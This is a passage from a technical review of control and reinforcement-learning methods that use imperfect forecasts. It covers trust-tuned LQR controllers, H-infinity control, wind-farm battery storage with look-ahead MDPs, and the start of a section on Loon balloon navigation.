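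| Trust $\lambda$ | Cost if the disturbance comes | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.868 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 1.618 | 0 |

With trust $\lambda$, the cost is $0.618 + (1-\lambda)^2$ if the disturbance comes and $\lambda^2$ if it does not. Half trust, $\lambda = 1/2$, costs 0.25 more than the best possible in both cases, and any other $\lambda$ exceeds the best possible by more than 0.25 in one of them. If the disturbance comes with a known probability $p$, the average cost is lowest at $\lambda = p$. Li and colleagues assume that this probability is unknown.

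### Consistency and robustness

The competitive ratio is the controller's cost divided by the lowest possible cost with every disturbance known in advance. For a given amount of forecast error, it is the worst case over disturbances and forecasts. A controller is $\beta$-consistent if the ratio is at most $\beta$ when the forecasts are perfect, and $\gamma$-robust if it is at most $\gamma$ however wrong they are.

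If the disturbance in the example occurs, the ratio is 1 at full trust, 1.40 at half trust and 2.62 at no trust. If it does not occur, the optimal cost is zero and the ratio is undefined, so Li and colleagues exclude this case. If the disturbance is 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio at full trust is about 132, although the cost is only 0.82. A very large ratio can therefore result from a small optimal cost rather than a large cost incurred by the controller.

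For a fixed $\lambda$, Li and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

$$1 + 2\|H\|\min\left\{\frac{\lambda^2\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C},\;\; \frac{1}{C} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\overline W}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}$$

OPT is the optimal cost, and $H$ and $C$ depend only on the system. The forecast error $\varepsilon$ is a sum of squares that weights each error by its effect on the actions, and $\overline W$ is the same kind of sum for the forecasts themselves.

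The left expression is useful when forecasts are good. Its first term is the loss from trusting forecasts that are somewhat wrong, and its second is the loss from distrusting forecasts that are right. The right expression is smaller when forecasts are very bad. It does not contain $\varepsilon$ because the harm from following a forecast depends on the size of the resulting action. It is constant at $\lambda = 0$, but at any higher $\lambda$ it grows without limit as the forecasts become large relative to the real disturbances, so partial trust is robust only if the size of the forecasts is limited.

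The bound is more useful for seeing how the ratio depends on $\lambda$ than for estimating the ratio's size. In the scalar example, the constants in the proof give a bound above 40 for a controller that ignores forecasts, while the true ratio never exceeds 3.62.

A controller can also meet both definitions and still make poor use of forecasts that are nearly right. Li and colleagues show this with a deliberately crude controller that follows the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold and ignores them from then on. It is 1-consistent, and over a long run it is as robust as the best controller without forecasts, but it discards a forecast that is 1% off as readily as a useless one. Most real forecasts fall between perfect and useless, so the ratio at intermediate errors matters more in practice.

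### Learning how much to trust

The best $\lambda$ depends on the forecast error, which the controller does not know in advance. The self-tuning version therefore picks, at every step, the $\lambda$ that would have minimized the extra cost so far. That cost is quadratic in $\lambda$, so the answer is a simple formula:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sum_{s} \eta_s(w)^\top H\,\eta_s(\hat w)}{\sum_{s} \eta_s(\hat w)^\top H\,\eta_s(\hat w)}, \qquad \eta_s(w) = \sum_{\tau=s}^{t-1}(F^\top)^{\tau-s}P\,w_\tau$$

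Here $\lambda$ is the slope from regressing the actual disturbances on the forecast ones, weighted by their effect on the actions. If the forecasts predict a disturbance of 1 on ten widely separated occasions and it occurs on seven of them, $\lambda$ is 0.7. If the forecasts are always twice too large, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which corrects them exactly.

The rule gives all past data equal weight, so it reacts slowly when a previously accurate forecaster becomes unreliable. After 100 correct forecasts followed by 100 forecasts of disturbances that never occurred, $\lambda$ would still be 0.5.

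Li and colleagues bound the competitive ratio of the self-tuning controller by

$$1 + 2\|H\|\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}+C\varepsilon} + O\!\left(\frac{(\mu(w)+\mu(\hat w))^2}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right)$$

The middle term levels off at $2\|H\|/C$ as the error grows, whereas the left expression in the earlier bound keeps rising for any fixed $\lambda$ above 0. The bound's weakness is its last term, which depends on the variation $\mu$. This is the sum, over all time lags, of the largest change between two values that far apart. It stays small if the disturbances and forecasts are nearly constant. If they keep changing, as in any periodic motion, $\mu$ grows in proportion to $T$ and $\mu^2$ in proportion to $T^2$, while the optimal cost typically grows only in proportion to $T$. The bound then increases with the length of the run and gives no useful guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that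 it is not tight when variation is high.

### Three simulated systems

In the first experiment, a robot had to follow a cloud-shaped path and learned each target position only just before adjusting its velocity. When the robot's position is measured relative to the target, the target's movement acts as the disturbance $w$, so a forecast of the path is a forecast of $w$. Li and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts, averaging up to 5, although the target never moved more than 0.83 in a step. They ran each setting five times and kept the worst run.

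The trust parameter settled at every error level. When errors were small, the self-tuning controller performed about as well as a controller using the best of several fixed values of $\lambda$, chosen with hindsight, and it stayed close to that benchmark when errors were large. The path here is periodic, and the theoretical bound is useless for it, so the method works in at least some cases the theory does not cover.

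The second experiment simulated a charging station for electric vehicles with a battery behind each charger. The controller had to keep the batteries near a set level and buy energy before knowing which cars would arrive. One version had ten chargers and cars that each took 5 kWh, arriving about once every five steps. The other had 52 chargers and used the demand recorded at a real charging network on 1 November 2018. The self-tuning controller again came close to the best fixed $\lambda$ in both versions.

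The third was Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, with a constant force pushing the system. The controller planned with a linear approximation, while the simulator used the full nonlinear equations. The forecast errors had a standard deviation of up to 28 times the force. On average over 2,000 runs, the self-tuning controller was close to the best for small errors and among the best for large ones.

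In all three experiments the errors were random and followed the same distribution throughout each run, so past errors were a good guide to future ones. This is the easiest case for self-tuning. The worst of five random runs is also a much milder test than the adversarial errors the theory allows.

### H-infinity control

H-infinity control is the classical way to design for the worst disturbance, and it does not use forecasts. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Competitive Control*, define it as minimizing the highest possible ratio of the controller's cost to the energy of the disturbance, which is the sum of its squares. In the scalar example, the H-infinity controller raises the feedback gain from 0.618 to 1, so it cancels the whole deviation at every step. Each disturbance $w$ then costs exactly $2w^2$, whatever the pattern. The average costs per step over a long run are as follows:

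| Controller | Steady push of 1 | Alternating pushes of 1 and −1 | Independent random pushes, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts, full trust | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| LQR, no forecasts | 3.62 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| H-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Forecasts with the wrong sign, full trust | 11.47 | 2.29 | 5.13 |

H-infinity control protects against a steady push, the worst pattern for LQR, but it is conservative, meaning that it performs worse than LQR against random or alternating pushes. Correct forecasts beat both controllers in every column, and forecasts with the wrong sign lose to both. Under a steady push, correct forecasts beat H-infinity control at any $\lambda$ above 0.38. Lowering $\lambda$ limits the damage from a bad forecast, while H-infinity control limits the damage from a bad disturbance.

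Goel and Hassibi also derive the controller with the lowest possible competitive ratio when there are no forecasts, by turning the problem into an H-infinity problem for an artificial system with twice as many states. For a linear model of a Boeing 747, its competitive ratio is 1.77, so even perfect forecasts could reduce its cost by at most about 44%. In their simulations, this controller often beat both H-infinity control and $H_2$ control, which minimizes average cost under random disturbances.

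In the scalar example, no controller without forecasts can guarantee a lower ratio of cost to the optimal cost than LQR. The ratio for LQR is 3.62 in every column of the table, while the ratio for H-infinity control ranges from 2 to 10.

### When the model is wrong too

The main limit of Li and colleagues' method is that it assumes $A$ and $B$ are known. Ignoring the forecasts is a safe fallback only if the feedback part of the controller is safe, and that part is computed from the model. If the controller in the scalar example assumes $A = 1$ but the true value is 1.5, the total cost of a single disturbance of 1 is 6.22 without forecasts, compared with 2.63 for LQR designed with the right model. If the true value is 1.7, deviations grow by 8% per step and the cost is unbounded, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

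A wrong model also distorts the learning of $\lambda$. The controller estimates each past disturbance by subtracting the predicted state from the observed one. If the model uses $A = 1$ but the true $A$ is 1.5, then at a state of 2 the estimate is too large by 1. The self-tuning rule counts this extra 1 as forecast error, even if the forecast was perfect.

Worst-case designs can allow for an uncertain system, and *Robust Regret Optimal Control* (2023) includes a robust version of the competitive-ratio controller. Another option is to learn the system while controlling it. *Online Control of Linear Systems under Unbounded Noise* (2024) summarizes how regret, here measured as extra cost, grows with the number of steps $T$. If $A$ and $B$ are unknown, the costs are known and quadratic, and the noise is Gaussian, the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If the costs are also unknown and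 the disturbances are adversarial, the known bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. Prior knowledge can slow the growth to $\log^2 T$, according to *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024), if the designer correctly knows the system except for a few easily identified parameters. Ignoring constants, these rates give 1,000, 10,000 and about 190 for a million steps.

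Some methods learn and plan together. The controller in *Simultaneous System Identification and Model Predictive Control with No Dynamic Regret* (2024) learns a model of the unknown dynamics and disturbances from its own data and uses it inside MPC. Kounatidis and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Combined Learning and Control*, keep the available model, add penalties for its mismatch with the real system, and learn the penalty weights from data. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the cost of controllers chosen from a finite list using recorded runs. The bound covers expected performance on new systems from the same distribution, so it does not protect against a system unlike the recorded ones.

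### Mixing in a learned policy

Advice can also be a complete policy, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) combine such a policy with LQR for systems that have a known linear part and an unknown nonlinear remainder. They prove that a fixed mixture of two stable controllers can be unstable.

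For example, suppose one controller moves the state $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(4x_2, 0)$ and the other moves it to $(0, 4x_1)$. Either controller alone brings any state to zero within two steps, but averaging their actions moves the state to $(2x_2, 2x_1)$, which doubles its size at every step. The trust parameter $\lambda$ of the 2021 method cannot cause this growth because the feedback is the same for every value of $\lambda$ and the forecasts do not depend on the state.

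The 2022 method starts by giving the learned policy full weight and can only reduce that weight afterward. Li and colleagues prove that the system remains stable if the unknown remainder changes slowly enough with the state and action. For the scalar system, the limit is 0.38 per unit change in the state or action, so the theorem would not cover an $A$ of 1.5 instead of 1. The cost guarantee is weaker than the stability guarantee because it requires a learned policy that is already close to optimal.

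In Cart-Pole tests with errors of about 50% in the assumed mass and length, the combined controller stabilized the pole from large starting angles at which two of the four learned policies failed. In an electric-vehicle charging test, the researchers trained a policy on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the combined controller matched it on days from that period. On later days, when working from home had changed demand, the combined controller earned an average reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the learned policy alone.

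Trust in the policy falls by at least a fixed amount at every time step until the state reaches the target exactly. If that amount is 0.01, even an excellent policy has no influence after 100 time steps. This drawback matters less for a system that has to settle once than for one that new disturbances keep moving.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the 2021 approach to nonlinear systems with limits on the state and action. The equations have a known form but contain parameters that change over time, including the disturbances. For each of the next $k$ steps, the controller receives a forecast and a nominal value of these parameters. MPC then plans with $\lambda$ times the forecast plus $1-\lambda$ times the nominal value. After $k$ steps, when the true values for a forecast window are available, the controller adjusts $\lambda$ in the direction that would have reduced the error.

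This update removes the variation term from the bound. What remains, apart from terms that vanish over long runs under suitable conditions, depends on

$$\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2\,\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2}{\|\varepsilon\|^2+\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the forecasts and $\bar\varepsilon$ the error of the nominal values. The expression is never larger than the smaller of the two squared errors, so the controller does well if either source is accurate. For linear quadratic control, Li also gives a lower bound that matches up to constants. He states it for every possible controller, but the printed proof considers only those that use a fixed $\lambda$.

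In one test, a robot followed a path for 200 steps, with large errors added to some of the forecasts in the middle third. Ordinary MPC became unstable. The new controller quickly lowered $\lambda$ almost to zero during that period and had the lowest total cost. The pattern of the errors may have helped, because it repeated every five steps, the same length as the update delay. The controller in effect learns five separate sequences of $\lambda$, and during that period each sequence had either only corrupted forecasts or only clean ones.

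The safety guarantee relies on the very strong assumption that an action that keeps the system within its limits for one parameter value in the uncertainty set does so for all of them. A system with a limit of 1 and disturbances of up to 0.1 violates this assumption whenever the plan brings the state to 0.95. Robust MPC tightens its limits to handle this case. Li also assumes that the controller eventually observes the true parameters without error, so the method does not cover systems whose equations are themselves unknown.

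### Advice in the form of a value function

Some learned policies come with estimated Q-values, again expressed as costs. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren et al., 2023) shows how a controller can use these estimates to judge the policy's advice. Its algorithm, PROP, works in general MDPs whose costs and transitions may change over time. PROP starts from a robust policy's action and moves at most a distance $R_t$ towards the advised action.

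If the advice consists only of actions, PROP sets $R_t$ to a fixed share $\lambda$ of the distance between the two actions. A larger share improves consistency and worsens robustness, and Li and colleagues prove that this version of PROP cannot escape the trade-off. With the estimated Q-values $\tilde Q$, the controller can check the advice after every step by computing

$$\delta_t = c_{t-1} + \min_{v} \tilde Q_t(x_t, v) - \tilde Q_{t-1}(x_{t-1},u_{t-1})$$

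where $c_{t-1}$ is the cost just paid. If the estimated future cost was 10, the step cost 3 and the new estimate is 9, then $\delta_t = 2$, meaning that things are going worse than the advice implied. PROP subtracts a multiple of the accumulated $\delta$ from the distance between the two actions and uses the result as $R_t$, or zero if the result is negative. If the actions stay 1.5 apart, the multiple is 0.5 and nothing had accumulated before, this step reduces $R_t$ from 1.5 to 0.5, and a second step like it would reduce it to zero.

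With a suitable multiple, this version is 1-consistent, and its robustness approaches that of the robust policy as the run gets longer. The controller cannot make this check with only a list of recommended actions, because it never sees the cost of the action it didn't take. But $\delta_t$ is noisy in a random system, where a high-cost step may be bad luck, and overestimates can cancel underestimates in the sum. Li and colleagues prove their result but do not test PROP in experiments. The result also requires a robust policy under which the effect of any single deviation fades over time, which is hard to establish without a good model.

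## Storing wind power with multi-step forecasts

In linear control, a forecast adds a single term to the action. Controlling a wind farm's battery takes more planning, because its capacity is limited and energy released now is unavailable for a costlier shortfall later. In *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) model such problems as MDPs in which the decision maker receives forecasts of the next $K$ transitions before acting. They study how much these forecasts help and how to keep the computation feasible when using them.

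### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a bet pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the decision maker may decline it. Without a forecast, the bet is worth 0 on average. With a perfect forecast, the decision maker bets only when the bet will win, which is half the time, and earns 0.5 on average. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, a bet with a favourable forecast earns 0.6 on average, and half of all forecasts are favourable, so the overall average is 0.3. If the forecast is right only 40% of the time, following it loses 0.1 on average, but a decision maker who knew its accuracy would bet only when the forecast is unfavourable and gain 0.1.

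A forecast of known reliability never lowers the best achievable return, because the decision maker can always reinterpret or ignore it. Lu and colleagues assume that the decision maker can learn this reliability, so their method does not offer the protection against arbitrarily wrong forecasts that the previous section's controllers aim for.

The ordinary Bellman equation averages over next states first and then picks the best action. An exact one-step forecast reverses this order, because the decision maker sees each action's next state $s'$ before choosing:

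$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \big\}\Big]$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. For the bet, the two values are 0.5 and 0. The same swap occurs at every later step, and Lu and colleagues call the accumulated difference the Bellman-Jensen gap. If somebody offers the bet every day and $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap is 5.

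Forecasting more than one step ahead can help when a battery stores wind power, because energy released today is not available tomorrow. It adds nothing in the betting problem, where today's bet does not affect tomorrow's. Suppose the battery holds one unit of energy and the farm will fall short both today and tomorrow. Releasing the unit today saves 2 in penalties. Releasing it tomorrow saves 1 or 5 with equal chance, so without a forecast it is best to wait, which saves 3 on average. A forecast of tomorrow's price lets the operator release the unit today when waiting would save only 1, which raises the average saving to 3.5.

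### Averaging over forecasts

The most obvious way to use a forecast, adding it to the state and solving the resulting MDP, greatly increases the number of states. An exact one-step forecast lists the next state for every state and action. With 10 states and 5 actions, the list has 50 entries with 10 possible values each, so there are $10^{50}$ possible forecasts for one step and $10^{200}$ for four. A battery problem has fewer possible forecasts because the charge follows directly from the action, so only prices and wind need forecasting. With 10 price levels, 10 wind levels and 21 levels of charge, adding a four-step forecast still increases the number of states from 2,100 to 210 billion. If the forecasts give probabilities instead of exact values, the number of states is infinite.

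Lu and colleagues avoid this with what they call the Bayesian value function, which is the expected return from a state just before the next forecast arrives. It averages over all the forecasts that might arrive, so it needs only one number per state. New forecasts $\sigma$ arrive every $K$ steps, and the optimal Bayesian value satisfies

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{K-1}} \left\{ \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[r(s_t,a_t) \mid \sigma] + \gamma^K\, \mathbb{E}[V(s_K) \mid \sigma] \right\}\right]$$

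The inner expectations average over the uncertainty that remains after the forecast. The maximum is inside the outer average, so the plan can depend on the forecast.

The equation requires each batch of forecasts to be independent of earlier ones. Otherwise the last forecast would help predict the next, and the state alone would not determine the value. Weather can violate this assumption because a front may affect several batches in a row. Including the current wind in the state captures part of that persistence.

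The algorithm BOLA (Bayesian offline learning with online adaptation) has two stages. Offline, it collects sample forecasts, plus sample transitions for actions the forecasts do not cover. It then starts with a guess at $V$ and repeatedly updates it using the right-hand side of the equation, averaging over the sample forecasts. In operation, it receives a real forecast, finds the best sequence of $K$ actions using $V$ as the value of the final state, and carries out the whole sequence.

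The offline stage needs few forecasts, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because BOLA has to estimate an average for each state rather than learn a response to every possible forecast. In 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, four-step forecasts raised the return by 5.43% when starting from a low-value state and by 2.75% when starting from a high-value one. With more than about 500 samples, BOLA's policy with one-step forecasts achieved a higher return than any policy without forecasts could.

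The main weakness of the online stage is that BOLA commits to a sequence of actions, so if a forecast leaves some uncertainty, it cannot react to what happens before the sequence ends. The number of sequences also grows quickly, from 6,561 for nine actions over four steps to about 282 billion over twelve. In their 2026 extension, Lu and colleagues keep the same forecasts but let the controller observe the state before each action, which they call block feedback. The controller works backwards through the $K$ steps, and the computation grows only in proportion to $K$. Block feedback helps most when forecasts are poor. In a simulated production task without any usable forecasts, committing to fixed sequences did worse than an ordinary policy that reacts to the state.

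Choosing good actions also takes fewer sample forecasts than estimating $V$ accurately. After 2,048 sample forecasts in the production task, 95% of training runs had a policy whose return was within 0.001 of the best, although the average error in $V$ was still about 0.012. The controller receives the current forecast directly, so errors in $V$ affect only its estimate of the return after the current block.

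### What limited forecasts lose

Lu and colleagues compare their policy with an imaginary decision maker who knows every future transition. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and forecasts cover $m$ of the $A$ actions. From any state, the policy of the 2025 paper then loses at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{C_1 \gamma^K \sqrt{K \log A}}{(1-\gamma)^{6/5}(1-\gamma^{2K})}}_{\text{finite horizon}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\gamma^j\, \epsilon_j}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^K)}}_{\text{forecast error}} + \underbrace{C_2 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sqrt{\theta^2 \log\big(A^{t+1} - m^{t+1} + 1\big)}}_{\text{actions without forecasts}}$$

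Here $\epsilon_j$ is the forecast error $j$ steps ahead, $\theta$ measures how much rewards vary, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified constants. The horizon term shrinks roughly as $\gamma^K$. Errors a few steps ahead count for less than errors in the next step. If forecasts cover every action, then $m = A$ and the logarithm is zero, so the last term disappears.

An outcome may be hard to forecast because the action disturbs the system. Lu and colleagues give the example of a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and consumers that an operator runs as one. The market price is fairly predictable while the plant buys little electricity, but a very large purchase can move the price unpredictably.

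The 2026 extension replaces the horizon term with $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$, which has no unknown constant. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the largest possible return is 20. The horizon term is 16.3 for a four-step forecast and falls below 2 only at 45 steps. If the forecast error is $\epsilon$ at every step, the error term is $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $380\epsilon$. By the extension's measure of error, a yes-or-no forecast that is right 98% of the time has an $\epsilon$ of about 0.08, so its error term is about 30, more than the largest possible return.

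Lu and colleagues also construct problems where the losses are this large, for example by placing the decisive information just after the forecast ends. The bounds therefore cannot be much tighter in general. But they give almost no information about a particular battery, so evidence for a given battery has to come from simulation.

### The wind-farm battery

In the 2025 experiment, a simulated wind farm has promised the grid a certain amount of power and pays a penalty when it delivers too much or too little. It can charge or discharge a 10 kWh battery by up to 2 kWh per step. The price and wind generation data come from California's grid operator and were recorded every five minutes in 2020, so a four-step forecast covers only 20 minutes.

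Lu and colleagues tested horizons of one to four steps. Costs fell with each added step, and the first step reduced them most. When they added errors to the forecasts, the savings declined roughly linearly. Longer horizons saved more with accurate forecasts but were more sensitive to error, perhaps because the controller committed to a longer plan. At a relative error of 30%, costs at every horizon were still lower than with the controller without forecasts.

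Pla and colleagues, who reran the benchmark in 2026, report that the controller without forecasts planned as if the current price and wind would never change. Beating it therefore does not show that forecasts with 30% error beat the best policy without forecasts. They also report that the forecasting controller in the wind experiment was simpler than BOLA. It treated the forecasts as certain and gave no value to energy left in the battery at the end of the plan. Under such a plan, saving energy for use after the plan ends brings no benefit, a flaw that a longer horizon partly corrects. Some of the gain from longer horizons may therefore come from reducing this flaw rather than from the additional information.

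### Why updated forecasts are hard to use

A real operator does not have to wait $K$ steps for the next forecast, because weather services update their forecasts frequently, and each update overlaps with the previous one. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, show that using these overlapping forecasts optimally can be extremely hard. They assume perfect look-ahead, meaning that at every step the decision maker sees where each sequence of up to $\ell$ actions would lead.

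For $\ell = 1$ they give an efficient method. The forecast covers only one action, so what follows depends only on the next state. The remaining difficulty is averaging over all possible forecasts. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 100,000 combinations of next states from a single starting state. But the decision maker always takes the best available option, so it is enough to rank the 50 pairs of action and next state and calculate the probability that each is the best available.

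Finding the optimal policy is NP-hard for $\ell \geq 2$. After the agent acts, part of the forecast that influenced its action is still valid. For example, a driver who takes a side road only when the forecast shows it clear will always find it clear, however often it is blocked. The value of being on the side road therefore depends on the rule the driver used to choose it.

The proof uses a game in which the player is repeatedly offered a random set of $k$ lotteries. The player can either wait for another set or accept the current one and receive the largest prize its lotteries produce. To decide whether to wait, the player must know how good the best set of $k$ lotteries is, and finding that set is a known NP-hard problem. The original proof needed a discount factor very close to 1, so that waiting barely reduced the value of a prize. In their later paper, Pla and colleagues give the player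 a small reward for waiting, which makes the hardness result hold for every fixed rational discount factor.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Using forecasts in separate batches, as BOLA does, is one way to avoid the difficulty, but batches of a fixed length can waste most of the information. In one example, a one-step corridor leads to ten two-way choices in a row. Each of the 1,024 routes ends in a prize of 1 with probability 1/1,024, and the player can see ten steps ahead. At the first choice, the player can see every prize, and there is a 63% chance that at least one route has one. But a ten-step batch that starts in the corridor stops one choice short of the prizes, and by the next batch only two routes are still within reach. With the best fixed length, six steps, the player wins a prize about 3% of the time.

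This is a small case of an example by Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*. Merlis's solution is to let the length of the batch depend on the state. With $V_h(s)$ as the value of starting a batch in state $s$ at step $h$, the equation is

$$V_h(s) = \max_{B \le \ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\text{plans}} \left\{ \sum_{t=h}^{h+B-1} r_t + V_{h+B}(s_{h+B}) \right\}\right]$$

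The decision maker first picks the batch length $B$, then sees $B$ steps of look-ahead and chooses a plan. In the example, the best policy uses a batch of one step in the corridor and ten at the first choice. Because batches never overlap, the value again depends only on the state and the time, which keeps the computation manageable.

Replanning at every step, as MPC does, is not a reliable alternative. Suppose the player must first choose between the tree of ten choices and a straight road with a certain prize of 1/32 at the end, before any prizes are visible. A standard MPC scheme calculates values backwards from the final states. Each final state in the tree offers two lotteries and is worth about 1/512 by itself, so the controller takes the straight road. The tree is worth about 0.63, however, because the player will see which prizes are real and can steer towards one. Merlis proves that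 any MPC scheme that calculates values backwards in this way can fail just as badly, even though suitable values would make MPC optimal in the same examples.

Adaptive batching still leaves updates that arrive mid-batch unused. Pla and colleagues use every update but accept a near-optimal policy. They draw $N$ complete transition tables from the known kernel and solve a smaller problem in which only these tables can occur. That problem has $|\mathcal{S}|N^{\ell}$ states, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of original states. The planner uses the real forecast for the steps it covers and the sampled tables for later steps, then carries out one action before planning again. For any fixed $\ell$, this method gets as close to the optimum as desired, with high probability, in time polynomial in the problem size. But the time grows exponentially with $\ell$, so the method suits short forecasts.

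Perfect look-ahead also makes learning easier when the kernel is unknown. Each forecast shows what every action would lead to, including actions not taken, so Pla and colleagues' learner does not need to explore. For example, the operator in the first section could service the machine every day and still learn from each morning's ticket whether it would have broken down without service.

### Two storage tests under noise

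Pla and colleagues tested their planner on the wind-farm benchmark with forecasts of one to three steps and relative errors from 0 to 100%. They compared it with the simplified controller from the 2025 experiment, with BOLA as its designers described it, and with MPC without an end value. They ran all four on the same prices, wind and forecast errors. Before planning, their method and the full version of BOLA converted each noisy forecast into probabilities by checking which past prices and wind levels could have produced it. Pla and colleagues report that their planner performed substantially better than the existing methods.

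The comparison covers 3,000 five-minute steps, or about ten days. Repeating it with ten sets of forecast errors shows how much those errors matter, but not how the ranking would change in a different season. The methods that used probabilities were also given the true size of the errors. The planner used only 8 sampled tables, while its theoretical guarantee would require roughly 900 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms, to stay within 10% of the maximum return, so the theorem does not explain its success here.

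Lu and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they could compute the optimal policies almost exactly. They reduced about six months of California data to four conditions, each combining a high or low price with a surplus or deficit of wind. Each forecast signal was correct with probability 0.85 and otherwise drawn at random. The table shows the average cost reduction compared with the best policy without forecasts, a much fairer baseline than the one in 2025.

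| When new forecasts arrive | 1 step ahead | 3 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of each block | 8.6% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| At every step | 8.6% | 16.2% | 18.0% |

One-step forecasts again gave the largest single gain. Updating the forecast at every step saved about 3 percentage points more than waiting for the next block. The savings disappeared when the signals were pure noise. Despite the hardness result, computing the policy for updates at every step took only 0.42 seconds with five-step forecasts, because four conditions over five steps allow 1,024 different forecasts.

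The advantage of longer forecasts depends heavily on the simplified data. With block feedback, three-step forecasts saved 4.3 percentage points more than one-step forecasts. When Lu and colleagues divided the wind levels more finely but kept the forecasts as coarse as before, the difference shrank to 0.82 points with eight conditions and 0.66 with sixteen. The model also draws the condition independently at every step. Real wind usually changes little in five minutes, so a controller could predict much of what comes next without forecasts, and forecasts would probably save less.

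### Predicting the transition matrix instead

A prediction of the transition matrix estimates the kernel itself rather than the next few outcomes. It can reduce the data needed to learn the kernel, but it doesn't help if the kernel is already known. Lyu, Jiang and Cheung (2025), in *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices*, suggest that such a prediction might come from a physics simulator or earlier clinical trials.

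Their first result is that if the prediction's accuracy is unknown, no algorithm can safely use fewer samples than the best methods need without a prediction, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. An algorithm that stops early whenever the prediction is right will fail on a nearly identical MDP that has a different optimal policy and for which the same prediction is slightly wrong.

The machine from the first section shows why. If the predicted breakdown probability is 0.11, running the machine is worth 3.4 a day, more than the 3 earned by servicing it. If the true probability is 0.12, running is worth only 2.8, less than servicing. Telling the two probabilities apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 11,000 days of running, with or without a prediction.

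Lyu and colleagues nevertheless designed an algorithm, OpPMD, that benefits from good predictions without knowing their accuracy. It improves its solution in small steps. Before each step it uses the predicted matrix to guess the direction of the next improvement, and afterwards it corrects the guess with sampled transitions. Good guesses need only small corrections, so learning is faster. Let $d$ be the largest error in any row of the predicted matrix, measured as the sum of absolute differences. With $N$ state-action pairs and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples, apart from constants and logarithms, is at most the largest of

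$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \frac{N\min\{1,d^2\}}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon}$$

With an error of $d = 0.1$, the middle expression is a hundredth of what it is with a useless prediction. Even with a useless prediction, the bound is no worse than the earlier one for algorithms of this type. But other types of algorithm need only about $N/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples without any prediction. OpPMD's bound can be lower than that only if there are more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ actions per state, because of the first expression. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that means more than 20 actions, and the wind-farm battery has nine.

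The 2026 conference version, *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs via Predictions with Unknown Prediction Errors*, reports that the algorithm can surpass the best known limits in favourable cases. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which requires a good policy from every starting state, because OpPMD's guarantee covers only the average over a given distribution of starting states. In the 2025 paper's experiment, on one simple MDP, an accurate matrix sped up learning.

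## Steering stratospheric balloons with wind forecasts

Some of the storage controllers had exact figures for the size of their forecast errors, but a balloon's controller has only a rough wind forecast for every altitude and a good measurement at the balloon's own position. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Bellemare, Candido and colleagues describe how they trained a neural network to fly balloons under these conditions. The balloons belonged to Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and supplied mobile internet from about 20 km up.

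A Loon balloon drifts with the wind. Its controller can pump air in to sink, release air to rise, or wait. Winds at different altitudes often blow in different directions, so changing altitude can bring a balloon back after it drifts away. The task, called station-keeping, is to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. Crossing the full altitude range takes two to four hours. Sinking drains the battery, which the solar panels recharge only by day, while rising uses almost no power. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) gives the number of possible decision sequences as $3^{960}$, which matches choosing among three actions every three minutes for two days.

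### Correcting the forecast with the balloon's own measurements

Loon took its main forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021), in *Loon Library*, compared these forecasts with the winds that Loon's balloons measured. The mean error was about 4.5 metres per second even for current winds, and about 7 metres per second for winds ten days ahead. An error of 4.5 metres per second puts a balloon 50 km off its predicted course in about three hours.

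Loon therefore used a Gaussian process to predict the forecast's error from recent measurements. Suppose the balloon has just measured a wind $w_0$ where the forecast was $f_0$, and that forecast errors typically have a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. For one wind component and a single exact measurement, the corrected wind and its uncertainty at another altitude, where the forecast is $f$, are

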